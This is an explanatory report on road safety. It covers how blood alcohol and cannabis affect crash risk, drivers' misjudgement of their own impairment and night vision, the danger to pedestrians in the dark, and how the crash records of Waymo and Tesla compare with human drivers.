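Even in a laboratory, predicting BAC from the amount a person drinks is imprecise. Garrisson and colleagues gave people doses of vodka based on their weight, aiming for BACs of 0.05% and 0.08%. The averages were 0.04% and 0.07%, and individual BACs after the larger dose ranged from 0.05% to 0.09%. On the Virginia Beach curve, the relative risk of a crash rises from 2.1 at 0.05% to 4.7 at 0.09%. Jongen, Vuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Alcohol calibration of tests measuring skills related to car driving*, calculated doses from each person's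 body water, but they still checked people's breath repeatedly and gave more alcohol to anyone whose level was too low. A party guest whose friends keep refilling her glass has much less information for estimating her BAC.

People who judge by how they feel also make mistakes. Garrisson and colleagues cite studies from 2002 and 2021 in which drinkers tended to underestimate their BAC. Whether someone guesses too high or too low could depend on how much they have drunk, even if alcohol doesn't affect their judgement. Suppose a woman has no idea of her BAC and guesses 0.06% every time. Her guess will be 0.03 percentage points too high when her BAC is 0.03%, and 0.06 points too low when it is 0.12%. Her guesses have no resolution, like those of Ann, who gave the same risk estimate every night. An experimenter who saw only her errors might conclude that drinking had made a cautious person overconfident.

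Researchers could test whether alcohol itself distorts drinkers' guesses of their blood alcohol level by giving sober people the same information about drinks, body weight and time, and seeing whether they guess better. For road safety, the same underestimate matters more at higher levels, whatever its cause, because the risk curve gets steeper. On the Virginia Beach curve, mistaking 0.10% for 0.08% underestimates the relative risk by 1.7, while mistaking 0.15% for 0.13% underestimates it by 3.1.

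### Who feels drunk?

People feel drunker when they have more alcohol in their blood. Motoi, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between self-reported intoxication and psychomotor vigilance task performance after alcohol intake*, gave 93 young adults in Japan a moderate dose of vodka. The participants rated their drunkenness from 0 to 100 and took a five-minute test in which they pressed a key as soon as a counter appeared, with any response slower than 355 milliseconds counted as a lapse of attention. Forty minutes after they started drinking, participants with more alcohol on their breath felt drunker and had more lapses. Both links were modest, with standardised coefficients of 0.28 for feeling drunk and 0.27 for lapses, where 1 would be a perfect match if nothing else played a part.

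People who usually drank more also felt less drunk at the same breath alcohol level. For each extra point on a 12-point questionnaire about drinking habits, people rated their drunkenness 4.5 points lower. The average person's rating would fall by about that much during 20 minutes of sobering up, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 48 minutes.

Motoi and colleagues conclude that regular drinking dulls the feeling of drunkenness without protecting attention. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. At 40 minutes, the coefficient linking drinking habits to felt drunkenness was −0.24, while the one linking them to lapses was −0.14 and wasn't statistically significant. Regular drinkers may have been slightly less impaired, and a sample of 93 people is too small to rule that out. Still, a frequent drinker has reason to be wary of comparing how she feels with how a friend looks after the same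 number of glasses.

Physical reactions can have the opposite effect. Some participants carried a gene variant, common in East Asia, that slows the breakdown of a toxic by-product of alcohol and can cause flushing and palpitations. They felt drunker than the others at the same breath alcohol level, but their lapse rates were no different. People seem to judge their drunkenness partly by signs such as a hot face, which are a poor guide to how quickly they would brake.

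The people who feel least drunk may also be the ones who drink most. Motoi and colleagues cite field studies in bars that found heavier habitual drinkers had higher breath alcohol and were more likely to drink enough to impair their driving, even when they were the designated driver.

### Feeling sober on the way down

Suppose the woman's BAC peaks at 0.10% at midnight. It passed 0.08% at about eleven, while she was still drinking, and will fall back to that level at about one, when she will probably feel less drunk than she did at eleven. Researchers call this acute tolerance, meaning that the effects of a given BAC feel weaker later in the same bout of drinking. Garrisson and colleagues take their account of it from a 2009 study of binge drinkers by Marczinski and Fillmore.

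Because of acute tolerance, a drinker who decides by how she feels would refuse to drive at 11 p.m. but drive at 1 a.m. with the same amount of alcohol in her blood. This would do no harm if her driving recovered as quickly as her feelings. If her driving recovers more slowly, she is most likely to misjudge it around the time people tend to leave parties.

The evidence that the feeling of being drunk fades is fairly good. In *Association of cerebellar and pre-motor cortex gray matter density with subjective intoxication*, 89 people rated how drunk they felt in an alcohol session and a placebo session. The average rating with alcohol was 38 while BAC was rising and 30 while it was falling. The average rating with placebo also fell, from 9 to 5. This drop was almost half as large as the drop with alcohol, perhaps because people lost interest in a drink that had no effect. The rest of the drop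 with alcohol is a sign of acute tolerance only if BAC was as high at the later rating as at the earlier one.

It's harder to show that driving fails to recover as BAC falls. A 2017 review of 26 articles by Holland and Ferner, as reported by Garrisson and colleagues, found that people made twice as many errors in driving simulators while BAC was falling as while it was rising. But BAC rises before it falls, so people are also more tired or bored by the later test. Comparing the results with those after a placebo helps to separate the effects of alcohol from those of tiredness and boredom. In the experiment by Garrisson and colleagues, weaving got worse between the first and second 20 minutes of an hour's drive at the higher dose of alcohol, but didn't clearly increase after placebo. That suggests alcohol makes a long drive more wearing, but the researchers didn't measure BAC during the drive,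 so they can't say how much of it took place while BAC was falling.

Attention can also stay impaired at a low BAC. In the Japanese experiment, participants still had more lapses at 100 minutes than before drinking, although their average breath alcohol was by then below Japan's legal limit, equivalent to a BAC of about 0.03%. People with more alcohol on their breath still felt drunker, but breath alcohol no longer predicted who had more lapses. The experiment had no placebo group, so repeated testing may explain some of the increase in lapses.

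Waiting helps, but slowly. In that experiment, breath alcohol fell by the equivalent of about 0.019 points of BAC an hour. At that rate, the woman would need an hour to get from 0.10% to 0.08%, more than two and a half hours to reach 0.05%, and over five hours to reach zero. On the Virginia Beach curve, the first hour would cut her relative risk from 5.6 to 3.9. She would also have been awake for 19 hours by then, so tiredness would offset some of the benefit of sobering up.

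### How drinkers rate their own driving

People can know they are drunk and still believe they drive well enough. Garrisson and colleagues tested this with 17 adults aged 20 to 30. Each came to the laboratory three times and drank a placebo or one of two doses of vodka, without being told which. After a simulated motorway drive of about an hour, they marked on a line how well they had driven, with "I drove normally" at the midpoint. The researchers also measured how much the car weaved.

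| | Placebo | BAC about 0.04% | BAC about 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving | 21.1 cm | 22.0 cm | 25.2 cm |
| Own rating of the drive (0–100) | 57.9 | 54.9 | 54.6 |

At a blood alcohol level of 0.07%, the drivers weaved 19% more than after placebo, yet on average they still rated their driving slightly better than normal. Their ratings fell by about three points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment had only 17 people and their ratings varied widely, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of confidence.

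Weaving increased by 4.1 cm on average, but the change varied widely between drivers (the standard deviation was 5.2 cm), so several probably weaved no more than usual and were right to say they had driven normally. Because the researchers compared only group averages, their results don't show whether the drivers who got worse rated their driving lower than those who didn't.

Other experiments, reviewed by Garrisson and colleagues, had mixed results. Verster and Roth found that people with a BAC of 0.05% couldn't accurately judge changes in their own driving. Harrison and Fillmore (2011) found that people at 0.081% to 0.09% could tell their driving was impaired, as long as driving was their only task. Drivers may notice large impairments but miss small ones, which would explain both findings. If so, they would start to notice at about the BAC where crash risk is four times normal, and would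 miss much of the increase in risk before that.

So drinkers keep some resolution. They feel much drunker after alcohol than after placebo, and at higher BACs some also recognise that they are driving worse. Their calibration is harder to measure, because a mark on a line between "exceptionally poor" and "exceptionally well" doesn't correspond to any particular crash risk. The best evidence of poor calibration is that drinkers tend to underestimate their BAC, since those estimates can be compared with a true value. A driver could notice every extra drink and still think that a BAC of 0.10% makes her slightly more likely to crash, when it makes her several times more likely.

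### Narrowed attention or unnoticed mistakes?

In 1990, Steele and Josephs offered one explanation for poor judgement after drinking. Their theory, alcohol myopia, is that alcohol reduces how much a person can attend to, so she concentrates on whatever is most prominent and neglects the rest. At one in the morning, she might think about the cold, the car keys in her hand and her bed, and overlook the small chance of a crash. Garrisson and colleagues suggest that a drunk driver may likewise concentrate on some parts of driving at the expense of others.

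Alcohol seems to impair divided attention at very low doses. Jongen and colleagues tested 24 volunteers at BACs of about 0.02%, 0.05% and 0.08%. When participants had to keep a moving bar centred on a screen while watching for a digit at the edges, they did worse than after placebo at all three levels. Their balance and their reactions in a simpler vigilance test got worse only at 0.05% and above. Supervising an automated car also requires watching several things at once, so this impairment matters there too.

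Harrison and Fillmore's experiment bears more directly on self-assessment. When drivers were given a second task that divided their attention, they drove worse but no longer recognised that they were impaired. The theory predicts this because the second task leaves less attention for noticing one's own driving. But sober drivers may also lose track of how well they are driving when they have a second task. To show that alcohol is responsible, an experiment has to find that the second task reduces awareness more in drunk people than in sober ones.

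In 2002, Ridderinkhof and colleagues proposed instead that alcohol weakens people's ability to detect their own errors. A driver who doesn't notice that she has drifted towards the verge won't correct the drift promptly or remember it when asked how she drove. On this account, she would misjudge her driving even on an empty road with nothing to distract her.

Reaction-time tests offer some indirect evidence that drinkers fail to notice their mistakes. People who notice a mistake often slow down to avoid another. Garrisson and colleagues cite experiments at BACs of 0.066% to 0.08% in which participants made more errors without slowing down, as they would if they hadn't noticed the errors. Their own participants, however, became both slower and less accurate at 0.07%. The typical reaction time rose from 397 to 423 milliseconds, and the typical number of errors in 80 trials rose from none to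 one. Neither result is conclusive, because counting errors doesn't show whether people noticed them. An experimenter would have to ask participants after each trial whether they had made a mistake, or look for a sign that they had noticed it.

A simpler possibility is that the effects of moderate doses are too small to notice. The increase in weaving at 0.07% was about 4 cm, spread over an hour, and a sober driver might not have noticed it either. This would explain why people start to notice the effects only at higher doses, without any specific damage to self-awareness. It wouldn't explain why an extra task removed drivers' awareness of their impairment at 0.08% to 0.09%, when driving was getting worse and the signs should have been easier to see. Narrowed attention explains that result best of the three.

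The explanations suggest different remedies. If alcohol narrows attention, a prominent warning might still work, because it would be one of the few things a drunk driver noticed. If she can't detect her own mistakes, asking her to think carefully about her driving won't help much, and she needs an outside measurement such as a breath test.

### Cannabis

Cannabis raises crash risk less than alcohol does, but researchers disagree about how much less. In Virginia Beach, Compton and Berning found THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, in the saliva of 7.6% of drivers who had crashed and 6.1% of comparison drivers. The unadjusted odds ratio of 1.25 fell to 1.05 after adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, and to 1.00 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.22) after further adjustment for alcohol. The original difference probably arose because groups that use more cannabis, such as young men, crash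 more often whatever they have taken.

By contrast, a French study of 10,748 drivers in fatal crashes, by Laumon and colleagues, linked cannabis to responsibility for the crash. *Cannabis Use and Car Crashes*, a review, reports that 8.8% of the responsible drivers tested positive for cannabis, against 2.8% of the others, an odds ratio of 3.32. The ratio rose from 2.18 at the lowest THC concentrations to 4.72 at the highest. An effect remained after the researchers adjusted for alcohol and other factors. But they attributed at least 2.5% of fatal crashes to cannabis, compared with 28.6% to alcohol.

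The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The French study looked at fatal crashes and who caused them. Most crashes in the Virginia Beach study were minor, and its comparison ignored fault. Dose probably matters too. Compton and Berning warn that a positive drug test doesn't mean someone is impaired, and that some drugs stay detectable for days or weeks. If many drivers who tested positive had already recovered, their normal driving would hide the danger posed by drivers who had just smoked.

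A cannabis user has less to guide her in deciding whether to drive than a drinker does. A drinker could correct her guess about her BAC with a cheap breathalyser and get a rough idea of the danger from the risk curve. A cannabis user would learn little from a positive saliva test, because it can't show whether she has recovered enough to drive.

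## How much worse do people see at night, and do they notice?

Darkness makes driving much more dangerous for pedestrians, but only slightly more so for people in the car. In some settings, a pedestrian's risk of dying in a crash is up to seven times as high in the dark as in daylight at the same time of day. Most drivers know they see worse at night. But dim light has little effect on the vision they use to steer, and many keep driving too fast to stop in time for someone in dark clothes.

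### Darkness at the same time of day

*Seeing pedestrians at night* (Wood, Lacherez and Tyrrell, 2014) reports that the road death rate per distance driven is two to four times as high at night as by day. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of darkness, because drivers at night are also more likely to be drunk or half asleep.

Clock changes allow a fairer comparison. When the clocks go back in autumn, someone who drove home in daylight at 5:30 pm one week makes the same trip in the dark the next, in similar traffic and no more likely to have been drinking. Fotios and Robbins (2022) explain the method, which they use to study how many people travel. Researchers choose a time of day that is light before the change and dark after it, and compare it with a control period over the same days. In an invented example, if pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 60 in the chosen window and from 20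 to 24 in the control period, the odds ratio for darkness is 3 divided by 1.2, or 2.5.

Researchers made before-and-after comparisons of this kind using fatal crashes in the United States from 1987 to 1997. The risk to pedestrians was up to seven times as high in the dark as in daylight. Light made little difference to how often single cars ran off dark, curved roads, so other causes, such as drink, tiredness or speed, probably matter more in those crashes.

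*Daylight saving time and fatal crashes*, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found a similar contrast in newer data when it compared the five weeks before and after each clock change from 2010 to 2019, Carrier Management (2024) reports. Fatal crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists rose by 13% after the autumn change and fell by 24% after the spring one. These differences are far smaller than a sevenfold risk partly because the researchers counted crashes over six hours each morning and six each afternoon and evening, and the light changes for only part of that time. Overall, the clock changes were associated with 26 fewer fatal crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, and 29 more involving people in vehicles. The researchers could attribute the whole drop of 26 to the light, but only two of the 29 additional crashes.

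Lost sleep can't explain the fall in pedestrian deaths in spring, since drivers lose an hour of sleep when the clocks change. If fewer people choose to walk after dark, the danger to each walker is even greater than the number of deaths suggests. *Characteristics of Pedestrian Risk in Darkness* also cites a 1993 analysis by Owens and Sivak, who found that drivers' drinking did not seem to contribute to fatal pedestrian crashes. Drunk drivers must still endanger pedestrians, given the risk curves for alcohol, but they probably don't account for most of the extra deaths at night.

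Street lighting appears to help. *Making Nighttime Pedestrians Safer Using Innovative Clothing Designs* cites Australian research in which the odds of a fatal pedestrian injury were 2.9 times as high as in daytime on dark streets with lights, and 7.9 times as high on dark streets without them. Unlit roads often have faster traffic, so lighting may not account for the whole difference.

If the woman at the party gets a sober friend to drive her home, the driver will no longer be drunk but will still have to look out for pedestrians on the same unlit roads.

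### What the eye loses

At night, a driver's surroundings have a luminance of about 0.003 to 3 candelas per square metre, according to *Assessment of visual function under various lighting conditions*. In this range, called mesopic, the eye uses both its cone cells, which work in bright light, and its rod cells, which work in the dark.

Contrast sensitivity, the ability to tell an object from a background of similar brightness, gets worse in dim light. A driver needs it to spot a person in a black coat on an unlit road. Oncoming headlights make this harder because some of their light scatters inside the eye and washes out the image. In *Night Driving and Assessment of Mesopic Vision for Older Adults* (Kimlin, 2016), 26 drivers with an average age of 72 drove a closed circuit at night with and without intermittent glare. Glare cut their recognition of pedestrians in reflective vests by 38%,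 but they slowed down only slightly.

Age makes all of this worse. Older eyes are more sensitive to glare and adapt more slowly when the light changes. Wood, Lacherez and Tyrrell had 20 younger and 12 older drivers press a touch pad as soon as they recognised a pedestrian in reflective clothing. The younger drivers recognised the pedestrian at an average of 252 metres and the older drivers at 129. At 60 km/h, an older driver would have about seven seconds' less warning.

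### Why an eye chart misses it

Most licensing tests measure visual acuity, the finest detail a person can make out, with high-contrast letters in bright light. A common minimum is 20/40, which means reading at 20 feet what someone with standard eyesight can read at 40. The test doesn't involve dim light, low contrast or glare. *Comparison of visual requirements and regulations for obtaining a driving license* reports that European countries have no agreed limit for mesopic (dim-light) vision or glare sensitivity.

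The older drivers in Wood, Lacherez and Tyrrell's study had average acuity slightly better than the standard for normal sight, yet they recognised pedestrians at only half the distance the younger drivers did. Across both groups, drivers with better acuity recognised pedestrians from further away (a correlation of 0.57), but this link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age (0.02). Contrast sensitivity followed the same pattern. The only test that still predicted recognition distance was a motion sensitivity test, in which drivers had to detect small movements in a field of dots (0.72 before adjustment and 0.44 after). This result is plausible because a walking pedestrian is a moving target, but it needs repeating because the study ran several tests on only 32 drivers.

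Wood, Marszalek and colleagues (2012), in *Even moderate visual impairments degrade drivers' ability to see pedestrians at night*, tested 28 young adults with their normal vision and with lenses that either blurred it or simulated cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Average acuity was 20/40 or better in every condition. The simulated cataracts harmed recognition of pedestrians more than the blur did, even though the researchers had matched the two for acuity. A driver with early cataracts could therefore pass an eye-chart test and still miss pedestrians she would have seen before.

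It is harder to show that poor night vision causes crashes. *A prospective population based study of the role of visual impairment* cites research in which older people with acuity between 20/40 and 20/50 crashed no more often than those with better acuity. Poor contrast sensitivity predicted later crashes, but not after adjustment for miles driven and other risk factors. Tests in dim light may predict crashes better. In another group of older drivers, those with poor mesopic contrast sensitivity had a crash rate 1.36 times as high as the others (95% interval 1.06 to 1.72). But the link held regardless of the time of day, so it may partly reflect general ageing of the eyes or brain as well as trouble seeing at night.

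### Why driving in the dark feels normal

Leibowitz and Owens proposed in 1977 that darkness harms some kinds of vision much more than others, an idea researchers call the selective degradation hypothesis. A driver steers largely by the broad flow of the scene, including what she sees at the edges of her view, and dim light leaves this mostly intact. But she needs detail and contrast to recognise a pedestrian or read a sign, and dim light takes these away. *Nighttime Driving and Visual Degradation* (Leibowitz, Owens and Post, 1982) calls the result "unjustified self-confidence".

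The hypothesis is plausible partly because drivers get little feedback about what they miss. A driver who steers badly sees the car drift within a second or two, but if she fails to see a man on the verge and he stays there, she never learns that she missed him.

The claim about steering has good support from driving simulator studies in which researchers blurred people's vision, dimmed the scene or narrowed the field of view. Blur and dim light reduced acuity but not steering, while a narrower view disrupted steering but not acuity. Because each change harmed only one ability, a difference in task difficulty can't explain the results. The researchers repeated the tests in healthy young drivers, who steered well even with severe blur and in extremely low light.

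Older people don't fit the hypothesis as well. In one of the simulator experiments, older drivers steered worse as the light dimmed, while younger drivers did not. *Visual Function and Driving Performance Under Different Lighting Conditions in Older Drivers*, a pilot study of people aged 60 and over, also found that participants weaved more at night with glare than by day. Older drivers lose more of their vision in the dark, but their worse steering may give them a warning that younger drivers don't get.

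The simulator experiments didn't test whether drivers notice how much worse they see at night, but a road experiment comes closer. Young, middle-aged and older people drove a closed course at whatever speed felt comfortable, without a speedometer, while researchers dimmed the headlights to as little as a thirtieth of their normal strength. People slowed down as the light fell, so they must have noticed something, but they didn't slow down enough to make up for what they could no longer recognise. The older drivers were more cautious. There was no traffic behind anyone to make them hurry, so misjudgement is a more likely explanation for the drivers' speed, although drivers on a test course may also assume that the researchers won't let them hit anybody.

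### Driving too fast for the headlights

Highway engineers use the term stopping sight distance for the shortest distance at which a driver can see an object in the road and still brake in time, as the Washington Traffic Safety Commission explains. It is the distance the car covers while she reacts plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

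A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, needs 45 metres to stop from 60 km/h (37 mph, or 16.7 metres per second). The car travels 25 metres before the brakes take hold and another 20 while slowing.

In an earlier experiment on a closed circuit, ten younger and ten older drivers responded when they recognised someone walking on the spot beside the road. With dipped headlights, the results were:

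| Pedestrian's clothing | Share recognised | Average recognition distance |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 5.6 m |
| Black with a reflective vest | 60% | 43.4 m |
| Black with reflective strips on the moving joints | 100% | 148.2 m |

The averages apparently count misses as zero, since the older drivers' average for black clothing was 0.0 metres. If so, the drivers who recognised the pedestrian in black did so from about 14 metres away on average. A car at 60 km/h covers that distance in less than a second, so it would reach the pedestrian before the driver braked. To stop within 14 metres, the driver would have to be going at 25 km/h. Full beam made the average distance for black clothing 3.5 times as long, but that is still only about 20 metres.

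Real drivers might do better or worse than the participants. They may brake for a vague shape before they recognise it as a person, and modern headlights may be better than those in the experiment. But the participants knew they were looking for pedestrians, while a driver on an ordinary road may not expect any. Glare also made recognition harder. With dipped headlights and an oncoming light, drivers recognised only 5% of the pedestrians in black.

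Pedestrians also misjudge the danger. In a similar experiment, people walking on the spot beside the road at night overestimated how far away an approaching driver could recognise them, and greatly underestimated how much reflective strips on their joints would help.

### How well do drivers judge their own night vision?

Drivers notice that they see less well at night. In *Self-perceived far vision quality and night driving difficulties* (Gené-Sampedro, Gene-Morales and colleagues, 2026), 115 Spanish drivers aged 18 to 63 rated their distance vision. For daytime driving, 79% called it good or excellent, but only 27% did for night driving. They could still be underestimating how much they miss in the dark.

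Older people with night-driving problems also seem able to judge how serious those problems are. Kimlin developed the Vision and Night Driving Questionnaire, which has nine questions about difficulty seeing when driving at night. She later gave vision tests to 72 of the people who had reported the most difficulty. Of these, 29 had good daytime acuity but moderate to high difficulty at night. The difficulty they reported correlated with their results on tests in dim light but not on daytime tests, so an optician might have told them their eyes were fine.

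The complaints also matched how people drove. *Older drivers' self-reported vision-related night-driving difficulties and night-driving performance* (Kimlin, 2020) found that, among 26 drivers on a closed circuit, those who had reported more difficulty performed worse, particularly in glare. Their answers predicted performance better than daytime acuity did. Discomfort from glare did not predict how well they drove, so a driver who isn't bothered by oncoming headlights may still be unable to see past them.

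Kimlin recruited drivers with concerns about their night vision, so this is evidence of resolution only among such drivers. Her studies leave out people who see badly in the dark but think they see well.

Gené-Sampedro and colleagues recruited more widely and found no such match. They measured how much each person's acuity fell in dim light and how much more short-sighted they became, a change called night myopia. Neither was significantly related to the difficulties people reported. The sample may have varied too little to show a link, because the researchers excluded people over 65 and anyone with eye disease. They also didn't test contrast sensitivity, glare or driving. Still, a younger driver who notices no difficulty at night may have night myopia. Leibowitz and colleagues note that special glasses can correct it if someone measures it first.

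### Who avoids driving at night?

Poor self-assessment would matter less if the drivers with the worst night vision stayed off the roads after dark, and to some extent they do. Wood, Lacherez and Tyrrell cite large studies in which older people with poorer contrast sensitivity, or poorer low-contrast acuity in glare, were more likely to restrict their night driving. *The Association Between Visual Abilities and Objectively Measured Driving Space Exposure*, which recorded where older people drove, also found that those with poorer vision avoided more driving situations, but the correlations were small.

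These drivers' caution may help explain why eye tests predict crashes so poorly. If people who see badly in the dark drive less at night, they have fewer chances to crash, so their crash records make poor night vision look safer than it is.

But many people who avoid the dark don't see especially badly. *Night Driving Self-Restriction* examined 900 older people in Marin County, California, most of whom still drove. The women drivers had slightly better vision than the men on most tests, including low-contrast and glare tests, yet they were twice as likely to drive only by day. Men also reported fewer difficulties at night in the Spanish study. Some of the Californian women may have given up evening trips they could have driven safely, while men with worse eyesight were still driving after dark.

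## How safe are the automated systems, by day and by night?

Waymo's driverless taxis have about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Researchers outside the company reached a similar figure, although they relied on Waymo's mileage data. The safety of supervised driver assistance is much harder to measure, because drivers correct many of its mistakes before a crash happens. Glare, fog and dust can stop Tesla's cameras from working properly without the driver being warned in time. There is less evidence about how well automated systems handle ordinary darkness.

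### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those that police recorded for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. It counts every crash in which one of its taxis hits something or is hit, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
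|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the same method to the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes compares about three Waymo crashes with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Because Waymo's count is so small, the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 99%. The true count could also be higher, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get one in time. The estimate for all injury crashes is more certain. Waymo had about 182, where human drivers would have had about 1,023,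 and the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%.

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had two injury crashes that involved no other road user, compared with an expected 72, which is encouraging because running off the road is a typical mistake of tired drivers. But it had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of its total. They include crashes in which another driver hit the taxi from behind, which even a very careful driver can't always prevent.

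Waymo's record also seems to have improved. The company's explanation of its statistics uses an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The latest totals imply about 46 more in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The mix of cities changed over that time, so better driving may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a crash rate averaged over several years can be a poor guide to how safe the current software is.

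### How much depends on the benchmark?

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate, using a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The best estimate is that the taxis avoided 841 injury crashes, or about 514 without the correction. In a September 2026 post, Waymo presented this estimate as a minimum, and as a count of people rather than crashes, claiming that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported airbag crashes or serious crashes, so those two comparisons may understate its advantage.

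Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for location. Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, so it gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. This is sensible, since a taxi that drives mostly in central San Francisco shouldn't be compared with drivers in quiet suburbs, but it also gives Waymo's researchers considerable influence over the result. After the adjustment, the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

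The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to the road safety agency NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, the vehicle wasn't on a public road or no crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes. They judged which of these an ordinary person would have reported to the police. For example, they counted any crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

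Only 22% of the crashes passed this test, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo vehicles. Over about 50 million miles, their rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

IIHS gives no confidence intervals for these results, but chance alone could put the 68% difference anywhere between about 59% and 75%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count is a bigger source of uncertainty. But even if they had wrongly left out as many driverless Waymo crashes as they included, Waymo's crash rate would still be 36% lower than the human rate.

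The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes, so its taxis may still have a fair number of minor crashes there.

The IIHS analysis is independent, but it relies on mileage and crash reports from Waymo. Waymo also quotes IIHS's chief research officer on its website under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". NHTSA can take action against a company that misreports crashes, but nobody requires Waymo to publish its mileage. A small error in the mileage wouldn't change the result much. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%.

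Cruise, Zoox and the other companies didn't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for them. The good results therefore apply to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general.

### Drunk and tired drivers in the human average

Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers in the area, including those who were drunk, asleep or looking at their phones, so some of the taxis' advantage must come from the comparison with those drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a separate rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover in each city.

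But removing impaired drivers from the benchmark probably wouldn't change the result much. In the Virginia Beach study, fewer than 3% of the crashed drivers who gave a breath sample had a BAC of 0.08% or more. That share is higher in serious crashes, and tired drivers add to the number impaired. But even if impaired drivers caused half of the injury crashes in the benchmark while driving hardly any of the miles, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than everyone else's.

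The human average also includes very safe and very unsafe sober drivers. In figures Elvik cites, people who drove the most crashed about 2.5 times less often per kilometre than those in the middle group. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 5.6 times lower than the human average, so it probably compares well even with experienced drivers. This comparison is rough, though, because high-mileage drivers do much of their driving on motorways.

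Waymo's figures leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The comparison is fair because Waymo restricts the human data in the same way, but it applies only to trips off the freeway in places with little snow. If the ten miles home from the party included a stretch of freeway, the figures would cover only part of the trip.

### Is Waymo as safe at night?

Waymo's taxis run at all hours, but the company's published comparison with human drivers doesn't separate day from night. The official estimates of how far people drive are annual averages, so the company can't adjust for the time of day. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night. If the taxis do more of their driving at night than private cars do, which is plausible for a taxi service, the comparison understates how well they perform.

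There could still be a weakness in the dark that the overall average doesn't show, but the pedestrian figures limit how large it could be. Waymo's taxis had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 93. If a third of those 93 would have happened in the dark (the true share isn't in Waymo's figures) and all seven of Waymo's did, the taxis would still have had 77% fewer of these crashes in the dark, seven against 31. Because seven is a small number, the long-run average could be as high as 14, which is still less than half the human figure.

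The same reasoning doesn't work for injury crashes as a whole. If most of Waymo's 182 injury crashes happened at night, its advantage after dark could be much smaller than 82%. There is no particular reason to expect that, but these figures don't rule it out.

### What a supervised system's crash rate measures

Unlike a driverless taxi's crash record, the record of a supervised system depends on the driver as well as the machine. If the car heads for a parked lorry and the driver steers away, the trip counts as safe. A system could make a dangerous mistake every week and still have an excellent record with alert drivers. Someone who is drunk or half asleep would face the same mistakes but correct fewer of them.

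Tesla publishes figures for how far its cars travel between crashes with assistance switched on, and compares them with an average for American drivers. Even for a sober driver, this comparison is weak evidence of whether the assistance makes driving safer, because people use assistance more on some roads than on others, and crash rates vary widely between roads. Suppose a driver has one crash per million miles on motorways and four in town, and that the assistance makes no difference to either rate. If she does 90% of her assisted driving on motorways but only 30% of her unassisted driving, she will have 1.3 crashes per million miles with assistance and 3.1 without it. Her crash rate is less than half as high with assistance only because she does more of that driving on motorways.

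Teslas are also newer on average than other American cars, and newer cars tend to have better safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Owners would have some of that protection even with the driving assistance switched off. A fairer test would compare the same cars, on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off.

The definition of a crash can matter just as much. The human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, but only 1.06 crashes that set off an airbag in the vehicle being counted. A company that counted only airbag crashes for its own cars but all injury crashes for human drivers would seem to have cut crashes by more than two-thirds, even if its cars were no safer.

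Some mistakes in comparing crash rates make a company's vehicles look less safe than they are. According to Waymo, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company normally counts how many of its own vehicles have crashed. Comparing that count per million miles with the figure of 1.9 makes human drivers look about 1.8 times safer than they are.

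Researchers could do better with more data, some of which NHTSA has requested from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA wants the miles that Tesla's cars have covered each month since July 2024, divided between manual driving and each kind of assistance. With those figures, the agency could at least compare Teslas driven manually with Teslas driven with assistance.

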